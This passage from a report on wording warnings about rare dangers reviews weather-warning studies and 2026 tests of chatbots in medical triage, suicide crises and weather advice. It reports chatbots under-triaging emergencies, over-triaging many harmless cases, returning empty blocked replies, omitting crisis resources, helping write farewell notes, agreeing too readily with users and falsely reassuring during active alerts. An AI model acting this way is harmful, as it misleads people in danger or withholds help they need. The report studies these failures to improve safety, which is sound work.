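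These results don't support hedging in general. The 2020 review warns that broad statements, such as a reminder that nobody can be sure what will happen, can reduce trust in a forecast. It also recommends putting a number beside any probability word, as in "possible (20% to 30% chance)", because people interpret the words so differently. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) similarly found that numbers describe risk more effectively than words, and that combining the two may be best. OpenAI's 2025 preference for ordinary words over percentages goes against this advice.

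Emergency researchers and forecast researchers are partly answering different questions. Emergency researchers usually study situations in which officials already want everyone to leave or take shelter, so they judge a message by whether people obey it. Forecast researchers judge a decision by whether it makes sense given what that person stands to lose by acting or not acting, and sometimes the best decision is to do nothing. An AI system that knows little about what the user stands to lose has a reason to give the odds, but if almost anyone in the user's position should act, it has a better reason to give an instruction.

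### One comparison of the two formats

Fields compared the formats by randomly assigning 347 people to see either the Weather Service's usual warning map, with the danger area in solid red, or a version that used different colors for different probabilities. Each person saw three warnings. The first placed them near the start of the warned area, the second in the middle and the third at the far end, where the probability was lowest.

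People with the probability map thought a tornado was more likely to hit them than people with the red map did at the first location (6.50 vs. 5.58 on a seven-point scale), but less likely at the third (3.50 vs. 4.70). Averaged over all three locations, the probability map produced a weaker intention to act immediately (3.77 vs. 4.13 out of 5).

Fields attributes the falling scores partly to repeated exposure. But everyone saw the locations in the same order, so the thesis can't separate the effect of seeing a third warning from the effect of being further from the danger. The simplest explanation is that people read the map correctly. The probabilities raised concern where the risk was high and lowered it where the risk was low, as intended.

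Whether this protects people depends on what those at the far end should do. Ten minutes in a basement is a minor inconvenience, so even a small chance of a tornado could justify it. In that case, the red map may have led to better choices by hiding that people there faced a lower risk. If the precaution were evacuating a hospital, the probability map would probably be better.

Fields's thesis also reports that people who were more tired of tornado messages trusted forecasters more. But the question asked whether people begin to trust forecasters *less* when warnings repeatedly fail, and Fields doesn't mention reversing the scores. If the scores weren't reversed, people who were more tired of the messages were also losing more trust.

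*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two more experiments, which compared five probability formats with the standard map and found that the probability formats improved understanding. Better understanding won't always lead more people to shelter, since some will correctly see that their risk is low.

### What stronger language does to intentions

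Forecasters can also make a warning more forceful without changing the odds or the instruction. An impact-based warning describes what the storm will do, as well as its wind speed or location. Demuth and colleagues quote a news report about a 2012 trial in which five Weather Service offices could use phrases such as "complete destruction of entire neighborhoods likely". A fear-based warning is more personal and tells people they could die if they stay.

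Tornado warnings seem to work better when they describe the impact. *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* (Casteel, 2017) reported that such warnings led to more decisions to shelter than ordinary ones. The two survey experiments in *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* also found that people were more likely to choose a protective action when the warning described worse consequences, but beyond a certain point, worse consequences had no further effect. A developer may therefore gain nothing by adding stronger adjectives to a warning past that point.

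Results for other kinds of weather are weaker. In a 2015 survey about a hypothetical windstorm, described in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, an impact-based warning made people feel more threatened but no more likely to act. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during real weather, in which impact-based warnings again changed behavior no more than standard ones. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event.

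The most detailed figures come from *Is storm surge scary?* (Morss, Cuite and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 1,716 people in coastal areas that Hurricane Sandy had affected. The researchers told them about an imaginary hurricane two days away, with winds of up to 130 miles an hour, and randomly varied whether the message described severe impacts and whether it used frightening language about death. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to evacuate.

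Describing severe impacts raised the average from 4.84 to 5.16, and frightening language raised it from 4.87 to 5.15. Each change explained less than 1% of the variation between people. Even the mildest version included the wind speed and information about evacuating, so these are the effects of adding stronger words to an already serious warning.

Having evacuated before Sandy was the best predictor of intending to evacuate again. The order of the scenarios in the survey also made a bigger difference than either message. People who saw this scenario first gave an average rating of 4.43, while those who had already answered questions about other storms gave ratings between 5.10 and 5.35.

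Morss and colleagues also found that the stronger messages had about the same effect on people outside flood-prone areas as on people in them. Cuite, Shwom and colleagues (2017), who used the same survey, describe the ideal message as one that persuades people at risk to leave and everyone else to stay. In a real hurricane, extra evacuees from safer areas could block the roads for those who most need to leave. An AI system that answers one person at a time can avoid much of this problem by asking where that person is.

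### What stronger language does to credibility

In the Sandy survey, the frightening language led people to rate the information as slightly more overblown, at 3.35 on average compared with 3.17. Describing severe impacts didn't have this effect, although it raised intentions just as much. Neither message changed how reliable people thought the source was or how much they expected to trust it in future.

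*Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages* (2016) reports a larger drawback in an earlier Miami survey, which tested a message about the extreme impacts of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes onto land. People who received the message were more willing to evacuate, but they also rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable. A separate message explaining that evacuation works made people less likely to think the information was overblown. Everyone in the later survey received similar advice, which may be one reason the source kept its reputation.

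These surveys can't show what happens when a dire prediction turns out to be wrong, because the storms were imaginary. In 2020 the National Hurricane Center warned that Hurricane Laura would bring an "unsurvivable" storm surge. The messages in the experiments were somewhat milder, such as one from Demuth, Morss and colleagues that called the surge "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly". Anyone who stays home and survives after a warning like the one for Laura has good reason to think that forecasters exaggerate. A message that describes likely damage is less likely to leave that impression, and the Sandy survey suggests it persuades people about equally well.

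### The warning before Hurricane Katrina

Supporters of forceful warnings often point to a statement that the Weather Service's New Orleans office issued at 10:11 a.m. on August 28, 2005, about 20 hours before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana. Its author, forecaster Robert Ricks, warned that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks" and that at least half of well-built homes would lose roofs and walls. He wrote that people and animals caught in the wind would face "certain death" if debris struck them. The statement was so dire that people at first questioned whether it was legitimate, according to WBRZ's *The urgent warning before Katrina that changed weather forecasts* (2025).

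The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina August 23-31, 2005* (2006) judged the statement "highly effective" in reinforcing calls to evacuate. Local officials and the media used its language to prepare the public, and about 80% of people evacuated. This is reasonable evidence that the statement helped those organizing the evacuation.

The National Weather Service's assessment of the Hurricane Katrina statement doesn't show how many residents left because of the wording. The mayor of New Orleans ordered the city's first mandatory evacuation 49 minutes after the statement was issued. A hurricane watch had been in force for a day, and the National Hurricane Center was also calling the storm potentially catastrophic. The assessment team interviewed emergency managers and journalists, but it had no comparison group of residents who had received a milder statement. The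 agency was also assessing its own work.

The details of the prediction were less accurate than its fame suggests. The statement was almost entirely about wind and didn't mention flooding. Katrina's winds weakened from about 175 to 125 miles an hour before landfall, and the worst damage in New Orleans came when levees broke or were overtopped, flooding about 80% of the city. The statement also didn't tell anyone to evacuate. Its only instruction was to stay indoors once the strong winds arrived.

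Ricks could write "will" because the evidence was unusually strong. More than two days before landfall, forecasters had expressed above-average confidence in Katrina's path. The case is therefore little help in deciding how to word a warning when the chance of disaster is 10% or 30%, which is the usual problem for a chatbot.

The most useful lesson for developers may be that Ricks already had a template to use that morning, written by the Tampa office in the 1990s. The assessment team later recommended adding such templates to the forecasters' current software and agreeing on them with emergency managers in advance. A developer can likewise write and test the strongest warning before anyone needs it, when there is time to check every claim and notice a missing instruction.

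### Hedged answers from AI systems

Hurricane surveys can't show how people react to doubt from an AI system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closer, with a September 2026 experiment that tested hedges on right and wrong answers. The 210 participants studied recorded conversations in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place, then judged whether the system had chosen the right piece.

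The system's original messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the person's description. With only these messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and put hedges on the wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

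The hedges account for only part of the reduction, because precise descriptions alone had already lowered acceptance of wrong moves to about 59%. A chatbot could similarly name the facts it is reacting to, such as "you have both had headaches since you turned on the heater," so that the user can correct it if it has misunderstood.

The hedges brought no significant improvement when the system had to place them itself. Its uncertainty predicted its errors poorly, being higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague but barely changed when the puzzle contained similar-looking pieces, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. That would be a serious weakness in a warning system, because the hardest cases are often dangers that look harmless, such as a heart attack that feels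 like indigestion.

The experiment had five versions with an average of about 42 participants each, and a null result from such small groups doesn't prove that the hedges had no effect. Participants had nothing at stake, and judging puzzle moves may be very different from deciding whether to call an ambulance. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may be better at detecting their own errors.

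Most warnings about rare dangers need to express some doubt, but a misplaced hedge may put people off a right answer. The developer therefore has to make sure that the warning expresses doubt about the diagnosis, not the instruction.

### Certain about the action, open about the odds

A warning can admit uncertainty and still give a clear instruction: "This may not be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." If the chance of a heart attack is 10%, "You are having a heart attack" would be false nine times in ten. The combined message would be true every time, and its instruction would be right as long as the threshold for warning was below 10%.

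An instruction is honest if the system has good reason to think the person should follow it, even when the danger is unlikely. The system also needs a good reason to say "now". If the person could safely wait until morning, that word would create the false urgency that Anthropic forbids.

Combining the odds with an instruction should also damage trust less. If the hospital finds only indigestion, the patient can see that the chatbot allowed for this. In the road-salting experiment, adding the probability to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, also recommend presenting probabilities with the possible impacts and preventive action.

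But the Miami survey suggests that giving the odds doesn't always help. When people also received a probability for where the hurricane would make landfall, the other messages had less effect on their intention to evacuate. The researchers hadn't expected this. People may have taken the probability as a sign that the storm might miss them.

The wording "This may not be a heart attack" can lead readers to focus on the chance that it isn't one. Ripberger and colleagues found in their 2020 review that phrases about something happening make it seem more likely, while phrases about it not happening draw attention to the chance that it won't. They rated the studies behind this finding as relatively weak, but changing the wording has no downside. A better version is "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack, and you can't safely wait to find out." It is just as honest, and someone who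 stops reading after the first sentence will still know what to do.

Adding a number is harder when the odds are low, because a reader may take "10%" as a reason not to act, as some of LeClerc's students did when they saw a low chance of freezing. According to the same review, people find a risk more worrying when it is written as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100". A developer could use this to get more people to act, but choosing a format because it sounds worse comes close to manipulation. It would be more honest to explain why a 10% chance is enough to justify acting.

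A warning that combines odds with an instruction fails when the possible dangers call for opposite precautions. Someone who smells chemicals at home should go outside if the source is in the house, but should probably stay in and close the windows if a nearby factory is on fire. The right action depends on which source is more likely, so the system has to ask the user for more information or give an instruction for each case.

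A warning also fails when people can't do what it tells them. Before the first of the Georgia tornadoes that Demuth and colleagues studied, the Weather Service gave 19 minutes' warning, but seven people died in a manufactured-home park that had no shelter. Telling people to take shelter is of little use if they have none. A better instruction would name the nearest sturdy building or tell people to leave earlier.

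The warning "this could be a heart attack" is almost never false, so a developer could attach it to every mention of chest discomfort without being caught in an error. Users would soon learn to ignore it, as they may already ignore the advice to see a doctor that appeared in 97% of the replies Reis and colleagues studied. A developer should therefore count the warning as a false alarm whenever the danger was absent, even though the statement was true.

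### Moving from a hedge to a flat warning

A system can start with a hedged warning and strengthen it as the evidence grows. Before Katrina, forecasters issued a hurricane watch on the morning of August 27 and a hurricane warning that night, and began using the word "catastrophic" the next morning. The early alerts gave people time to prepare, and forecasters saved the strongest language until the evidence justified it. Some earthquake alert systems use two alert levels.

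Each warning level needs to be based on different evidence and call for a different action. If two levels call for the same action, people mostly learn to wait for the higher one. Having several levels of extreme language also adds little, since the tornado experiments found that describing worse consequences eventually stops changing what people intend to do.

The heater example shows how the steps could work. Suppose one in 2,000 people who ask a chatbot about a headache has a carbon monoxide leak, so the odds are 1 to 1,999. Each new fact multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the fact is among people with a leak than among people without one. The ratios below are invented, but they lead to the 30% chance in the original example.

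| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a leak | Step | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a headache | – | 0.05% | Hedge | "Headaches have many causes, and most pass on their own. Tell me if anyone else at home feels ill." |
| Their partner feels ill too, and it began when they turned on a gas heater | 60 | 2.9% | Advisory | "Turn off the heater and both go outside for ten minutes. If you feel better there, don't go back in." |
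| They both feel better outdoors | 14 | 30% | Flat warning | "You are both in danger. Stay outside and call the emergency services now. Your symptoms fit carbon monoxide poisoning, though there could be another cause." |
| They can hear their carbon monoxide alarm | 1,000 | 99.8% | Flat warning | "There is carbon monoxide in your home. Stay outside and call the emergency services now." |

With the losses assumed earlier, the assistant should ask a question first when the chance of a leak is between about 0.2% and 7.4%. Above that range, it should warn immediately. The advisory falls inside this range. It works as a question because going outside will show whether the symptoms improve, and it also gets the couple away from any gas in the meantime.

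The third message is a flat warning that is honest when the chance that the couple are breathing a lethal gas is 30%. It says without qualification that they are in danger, which is true of anyone facing those odds, and leaves only the cause open. When they mention the alarm, the statement about the cause becomes definite, but the instruction stays the same because 30% was already far more than enough to justify it.

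The couple don't have to go through the steps in order. If their first message mentioned a headache and a sounding alarm, the chance of a leak would already be about 33%, and the assistant should go straight to the flat warning. In its first two messages, the assistant also tells the user which new fact would make the situation more serious. This helps because people often stop replying, and someone who has closed the chat can still notice that they feel better outdoors.

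Multiplying the ratios is only right if each one takes the earlier facts into account. Colds spread between partners, for example, so two ill people in one house are weaker evidence of a leak than if people caught colds independently. A developer who ignored this would move people up the steps too quickly.

An assistant should take as much care when lowering a warning as when raising one. The 2020 review found that people worry more about a "moderate" risk when it has risen from "low" than when it has fallen from "high". If the couple report that the alarm has stopped, telling them the danger is now lower could easily send them back inside. The assistant should keep the instruction in place until someone has measured the air, and tell them, "Stay outside until the fire department has checked the house."

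## When chatbots should send someone for urgent help

In the heater example, the assistant estimated the danger correctly and acted on its estimate. In 2026, researchers tested whether real chatbots do the same when people describe medical emergencies, suicidal thoughts or severe weather. The chatbots usually noticed the danger but were less reliable at judging its urgency and telling the person what to do.

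### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than it needs. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, the month it launched. The test used 60 short written cases covering 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and vital signs and once with only symptoms and history.

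The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each vignette and collected 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether anyone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

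ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses came from just four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Many other vignettes described possible emergencies, but the physicians accepted either C or D as correct for those, and ChatGPT Health gave one of those answers 99.5% of the time.

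Of the 33 misses, 28 involved the asthma attack. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and in one version the test results suggested that respiratory failure was approaching. In a typical answer, ChatGPT Health said the patient was in no immediate danger because they could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The other five misses involved the diabetic patient, all in the version with lab results. In one of these answers, ChatGPT Health correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis as the likely cause, but called the patient's condition stable and again recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

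The researchers also tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including these cases would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure shows how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The results do show that it recognized obvious emergencies but nearly always failed on an asthma attack when the description included a reason to wait.

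It was also too cautious with many harmless cases. When the right answer was to stay at home, 65% of its responses recommended more urgent care. The share was 34% when the message included test results and 95% when it didn't. Some of this over-triage would do little harm, such as telling someone with hemorrhoids to see a doctor in the next few weeks. Across all cases with a single correct answer, 25% of responses were too urgent and 9% were not urgent enough.

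In borderline cases, the chatbot's recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when the message included a comment, such as a mention of someone playing down the symptoms, compared with 3% when it didn't. People often mention that a spouse thinks it's nothing, so a chatbot should be able to discount such remarks.

### How much the answer format matters

People don't normally ask a health chatbot to reply with a letter and forbid it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied to the study in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, for which they put the same 60 vignettes to six other models in four formats. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia, where they work. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

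| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording with the exam instructions | Letter | 17% |
| Original wording without the exam instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 21% |

The free-text answers look worst, but two AI judges had to convert each one into a letter. Every free-text answer they marked as under-triage received a C, although the models typically told the patient to get care that same day. The scale has no letter for "today", so sensible advice could count as a missed emergency.

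About 60% of the 720 free-text answers also left the final decision open, making escalation depend on something the patient should check or report, as did 34 of the 48 on the emergency vignettes. When the diabetic patient gave only symptoms, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. This is arguably better advice than any of the four letters.

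In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. Three models recommended the emergency room in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a lettered answer, but in every run when they could write freely. So neither format is a neutral test of what a model would tell a patient.

The reply casts doubt on the 52% figure but doesn't fully explain it. The 17% comes from different models, so ChatGPT Health may have been worse at triage than they were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suggest that 25% is the fairer comparison for ChatGPT Health, because it missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic variant they used. But that choice of variant favors ChatGPT Health, which got the basic variant of the symptoms-only asthma case right and the other 15 wrong.

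Physicians also disagree about whether the asthma case was an emergency. The physician who reviewed answers for the reply didn't think it clearly was, but three physicians and published guidelines supported the original study's label. If that label is wrong, the only errors left are the five in 32 responses about the diabetic patient.

A chatbot can give good advice without settling that dispute. If reasonable doctors disagree about whether a patient needs the emergency room, the patient is too likely to need it for a chatbot to recommend waiting up to two days. In the symptoms-only case, the models' typical free-text answer was to go to urgent care or an emergency room within hours, which would be acceptable on either view.

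### Psychiatric emergencies

Lab results rarely settle how urgent a psychiatric case is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, partly because the trials involved only 28 different emergencies.

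In all 23 misses, the model recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. The models often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. ChatGPT Health similarly treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to wait.

Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. The models did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level for them only 20% of the time. But about 95% of the errors were off by a single level, so at most about 40 of the roughly 840 responses to routine and one-week cases could have sent the person for immediate assessment, a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

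That compares well with the invented example of 10,000 cases. The models caught about as many emergencies as the loose setting, and their false alarm rate among people whose problems could wait a week or longer was no more than half as high. The models recommended immediate assessment for 48% of people who needed care within 24–48 hours. Going a day or two early is a much smaller mistake, though it still takes up an emergency department's time.

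Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The models ranked the cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers fitted a simple rule for each model to convert its answers into different levels, accuracy rose without an increase in missed emergencies. They tested these rules only on new wordings of the same cases, so the rules might not work as well on new cases. The result still supports setting the threshold outside the model.

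Having the chatbots escalate whenever they were unsure would have caught none of the 23 emergencies missed in this test, because the models had rated their confidence as high in every one. They did the same in about 96% of all their answers, so their stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

Real conversations would probably be harder than the test. The typical test message was about 560 words long and contained every relevant fact, while someone in a psychiatric emergency might write two confused sentences. AI models wrote the vignettes and messages. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, though they published each model's results and plan to release the data.

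### Recognizing a crisis without referring

A chatbot can recognize that someone is suicidal and still leave out the help they need. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Clinicians working with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The researchers scored 25 models against these lists.

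In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst. Some of the suicidal users in these conversations may still have gotten a referral, because a model could fail by naming a general crisis line when the clinicians wanted a more specific service.

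The researchers examined 200 of the failures. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of these conversations and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. It never offered a route to help in the other 5.5%. Across all 200 conversations, 18% of the final replies contained no route to help. Applied to the 35.3% failure rate, these figures mean that about 6% of recognized crises ended with a reply that offered no route to help, and in about 2% the model never offered one.

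In 21% of the longer conversations among those 200, the model had mentioned a way to get help earlier but left it out of its last reply. Not repeating advice is polite in most conversations, but someone whose condition is getting worse may need to hear the instruction again and may not scroll back to find it.

Models' judgments about what a good reply contains also seem to differ from the clinicians'. Rein and colleagues showed models pairs of finished replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had failed. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what to look for, but didn't prefer it otherwise. When the missing item was a resource, the model explicitly argued 39% of the time that leaving it out was right. Some of these arguments may be sound, and the researchers treat who is right as a clinical question that their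 study can't answer. But the results suggest that developers can't fix the problem just by making models better at detecting distress.

The models didn't respond noticeably better as the danger grew. They earned 70% of the available marks when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was already acting on it.

A user in crisis can also make what looks like an ordinary writing request. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still sometimes helped write a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death.

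Axios' *Study* (2026) found that models increasingly gave support and harmful help in the same reply. A chatbot might urge the user to call a crisis line and then write the farewell note, which treats the user's plan as a normal task. A chatbot that decides to send someone for urgent help should therefore stop working on the original request until it knows the person is safe.

OpenAI told Axios that the evaluation "shows encouraging progress" and said the company had more work underway. Transluce isn't fully independent of the companies it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that employees of the two companies donated 38% of its 2025 revenue. However, Transluce released the transcripts and scores, so other researchers can check its conclusions.

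### Long conversations

There is less evidence about how chatbots handle a crisis that develops over a long conversation. In DistressBench, models scored lower in conversations with several user messages than in single exchanges (68.5% vs. 74.2%). But nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages, and their cases may have been harder. In the same study, testers also held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one Google model. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them, most often by agreeing with the user too readily. The testers were trying to make it fail, so the results show that long conversations can go wrong, but not how often they do.

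Smaller studies had similar results. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicide risk. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes 810 simulated conversations in which risk rose as the conversation went on, most sharply for users with mania or psychosis. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases in role plays of 10 to 15 turns.

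A plausible explanation is that no single message in a slowly worsening conversation is alarming enough to trigger a response. Although none of these studies tested this, a developer could have a second model reread the whole conversation every few messages and estimate the danger, without access to the first model's reasons for not treating it as urgent.

### Crisis banners

A crisis banner is a box with a crisis line's number that some chatbots display alongside the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues used seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts to test when ChatGPT Health displayed one. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

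The pattern was hard to predict. In one scenario where the person had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included lab results and vital signs. In another, it appeared all 16 times with lab results and vital signs, but only seven times without them. In two other scenarios where the person had identified a method, it never appeared.

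Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a researcher as calling the banners "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts don't clearly support this. The banner appeared in 17% of responses when the person had active suicidal thoughts and a method, 24% when they had active thoughts but no method, and 6% when their thoughts were passive, such as wishing not to wake up.

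The result also depends heavily on one scenario that the researchers counted as active, although its title describes the thoughts as passive. Counting it as passive would raise the rate for passive thoughts to 39% and lower the rate for active thoughts without a method to zero, which would look much more like an inversion. With only seven scenarios, it is safer to conclude that the banner was unreliable.

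Banners may be the main protection that consumer apps add. Transluce found that, apart from banners, the apps weren't generally safer than the same companies' models accessed directly by developers. A company that builds its own chatbot on one of these models would have to add its own banner.

The cost-loss rule suggests a very low threshold for showing a banner, since ignoring one takes a second. But people who see it after every sad remark will get used to it, so the threshold can't be close to zero. The chatbot's reply should also contain the instruction to get help, because someone reading the reply may never look at the banner beside it.

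Safety software can also do harm by blocking the reply. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34% of conversations with an escalating pattern, but in less than 1% of those about suicide planning. A person in crisis could easily take an empty reply as a rejection. Software that blocks a reply should replace it with a fixed message that tells the person how to reach help.

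### Severe-weather advice without the alerts

A chatbot can also miss a danger because it lacks the necessary data. While testing a weather assistant in Tucson during a flash flood warning, the independent researcher Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen noticed that a version without access to official alerts had told the user there were none, when there were two.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) then measured how often such errors happen. The study replayed 117 real situations from October 2026 to an assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The National Weather Service had an alert in force in 69 of them. Another 32 were in the United States with no alert, and the remaining 16 were outside the country. In all four versions below, the assistant had the location and current conditions.

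| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm when there was no alert | Alarm of at least "moderate" when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert data, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alert data, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alert data, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alert data, production prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without alert data, the model described calm conditions or no immediate threat in more than a third of the cases with an active alert, and raised some alarm in nearly every case without one. Its warnings were therefore almost no help in telling whether there was an alert.

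Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts didn't help. It made the admission in only 12 of 69 answers, and 31 (44.9%) were still falsely reassuring, compared with 37.7% for the first version. That increase could easily be chance. The true rate for the second version may be higher than 44.9%, because an answer that both admitted the gap and reassured the user counted only as an admission.

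Alert data eliminated false reassurance, but under the neutral prompt the model still raised an alarm in 87.5% of quiet cases. Of those 28 alarms, 27 were only "minor". The finished product's prompt included a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added that one sentence to the neutral prompt, the share of quiet cases with an alarm fell to 31.3%.

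Removing the same sentence from the production prompt raised the share only from zero to 3.1%, or one case in 32. Something else in that prompt must also have been preventing alarms, but the experiment didn't identify it. A developer can therefore expect such a sentence to help a sparse prompt, but can't assume that it will be enough or that a longer prompt needs it.

The main weakness is that Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person who labeled its answers. Fadurudeen first labeled 9.1% of the production version's answers as false reassurance, then wrote more detailed categories, under which the figure was zero. The paper discloses this, and the new categories are defensible, but they don't count answers that played down an alert or addressed the wrong hazard. The production version gave seven of those in 66 answers.

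Labeling errors could explain a difference of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 26 falsely reassuring answers without alert data and none with it. The study also covered only one model during a few days in October, with almost no tornado or hurricane alerts and none at the Weather Service's highest severity level.

### Asking another question or escalating now

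Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that triage is a conversation, and that a test that doesn't let a chatbot ask questions can't show what it would do in practice. This criticism is fair, but users may not answer the chatbot's questions.

The earlier calculation of when to ask first assumed that everyone would answer. If one person in five instead closes the chat and takes no precautions, the expected loss from asking first in a real emergency rises from 11 to 28.8 units. The probability of an emergency at which the chatbot should warn immediately then falls from 7.4% to 2.9%.

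In Fadurudeen's study, the model sometimes received only a location and a request for help preparing. In all 69 of these cases where an official alert was in force, it asked what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance.

A conditional instruction avoids most of this problem. The models' advice to the diabetic patient covered what to measure, which result meant going to the emergency room, and what to do if they couldn't measure it, so the patient could act without replying. A chatbot can give the same kind of instruction whenever there is time for a check, as long as it sets a deadline and tells the person to go to the emergency room if they can't do the check.

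The condition also has to be something the person can judge. "Go if your ketones are high" works for someone with a meter. "Go if it gets worse" is much weaker advice for an asthma patient who has been wheezing for 12 hours, because people get used to gradual changes and may be too ill to notice them. If the person can only check by waiting, and waiting could be fatal, the chatbot should send them for urgent help before asking its questions.

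### What a missing data feed should trigger

The absence of an alert is evidence of safety only if the feed is working. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official alert is in force 5% of the time when people ask about the weather, and that a working feed shows 98% of those alerts. If the feed works and shows nothing, the chance of an alert is about 0.1%. If the feed is down, the chance is still 5%. With a warning threshold of 1%, the assistant can tell the user in the first case that no alert is in force, but has to give an instruction in the second.

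That instruction should be to check the official alerts, not to take shelter, because otherwise the assistant would send people to their basements whenever a server failed. Checking takes only a minute, so a flat instruction is justified even when danger is unlikely: "I can't see weather alerts right now. Check the National Weather Service before you go out." The assistant should not say that conditions look calm, because a worried person would most like to believe that part.

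Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish between finding no alert and not having checked for one. The software around the model can do this better than the model, because it can detect whether the feed responded. It could print a fixed sentence at the top of the reply, which would be more reliable than depending on the model to follow an instruction, as it did in 12 of 69 answers. It should also tell the operator about the outage so someone fixes it.

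An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset contained ten tsunami warnings that turned out to be tests, and the assistant's software had no filter to stop them from reaching users as real alerts. The production version also returned no guidance in three of its 69 alert cases, probably because the answers ran past a length limit. Ordinary software can help with both problems by discarding tests and displaying the official alert whenever the model fails to answer.

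In medical conversations, the missing data is usually a measurement. If nobody has measured a person's blood sugar, a chatbot shouldn't assume it's normal. But more data doesn't always lead to better advice. ChatGPT Health recognized the diabetic emergency every time it had only the symptoms, but missed it in five of 16 responses when it also had lab results, because it interpreted some of those results as reassuring.

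### Signs that should bypass weighing

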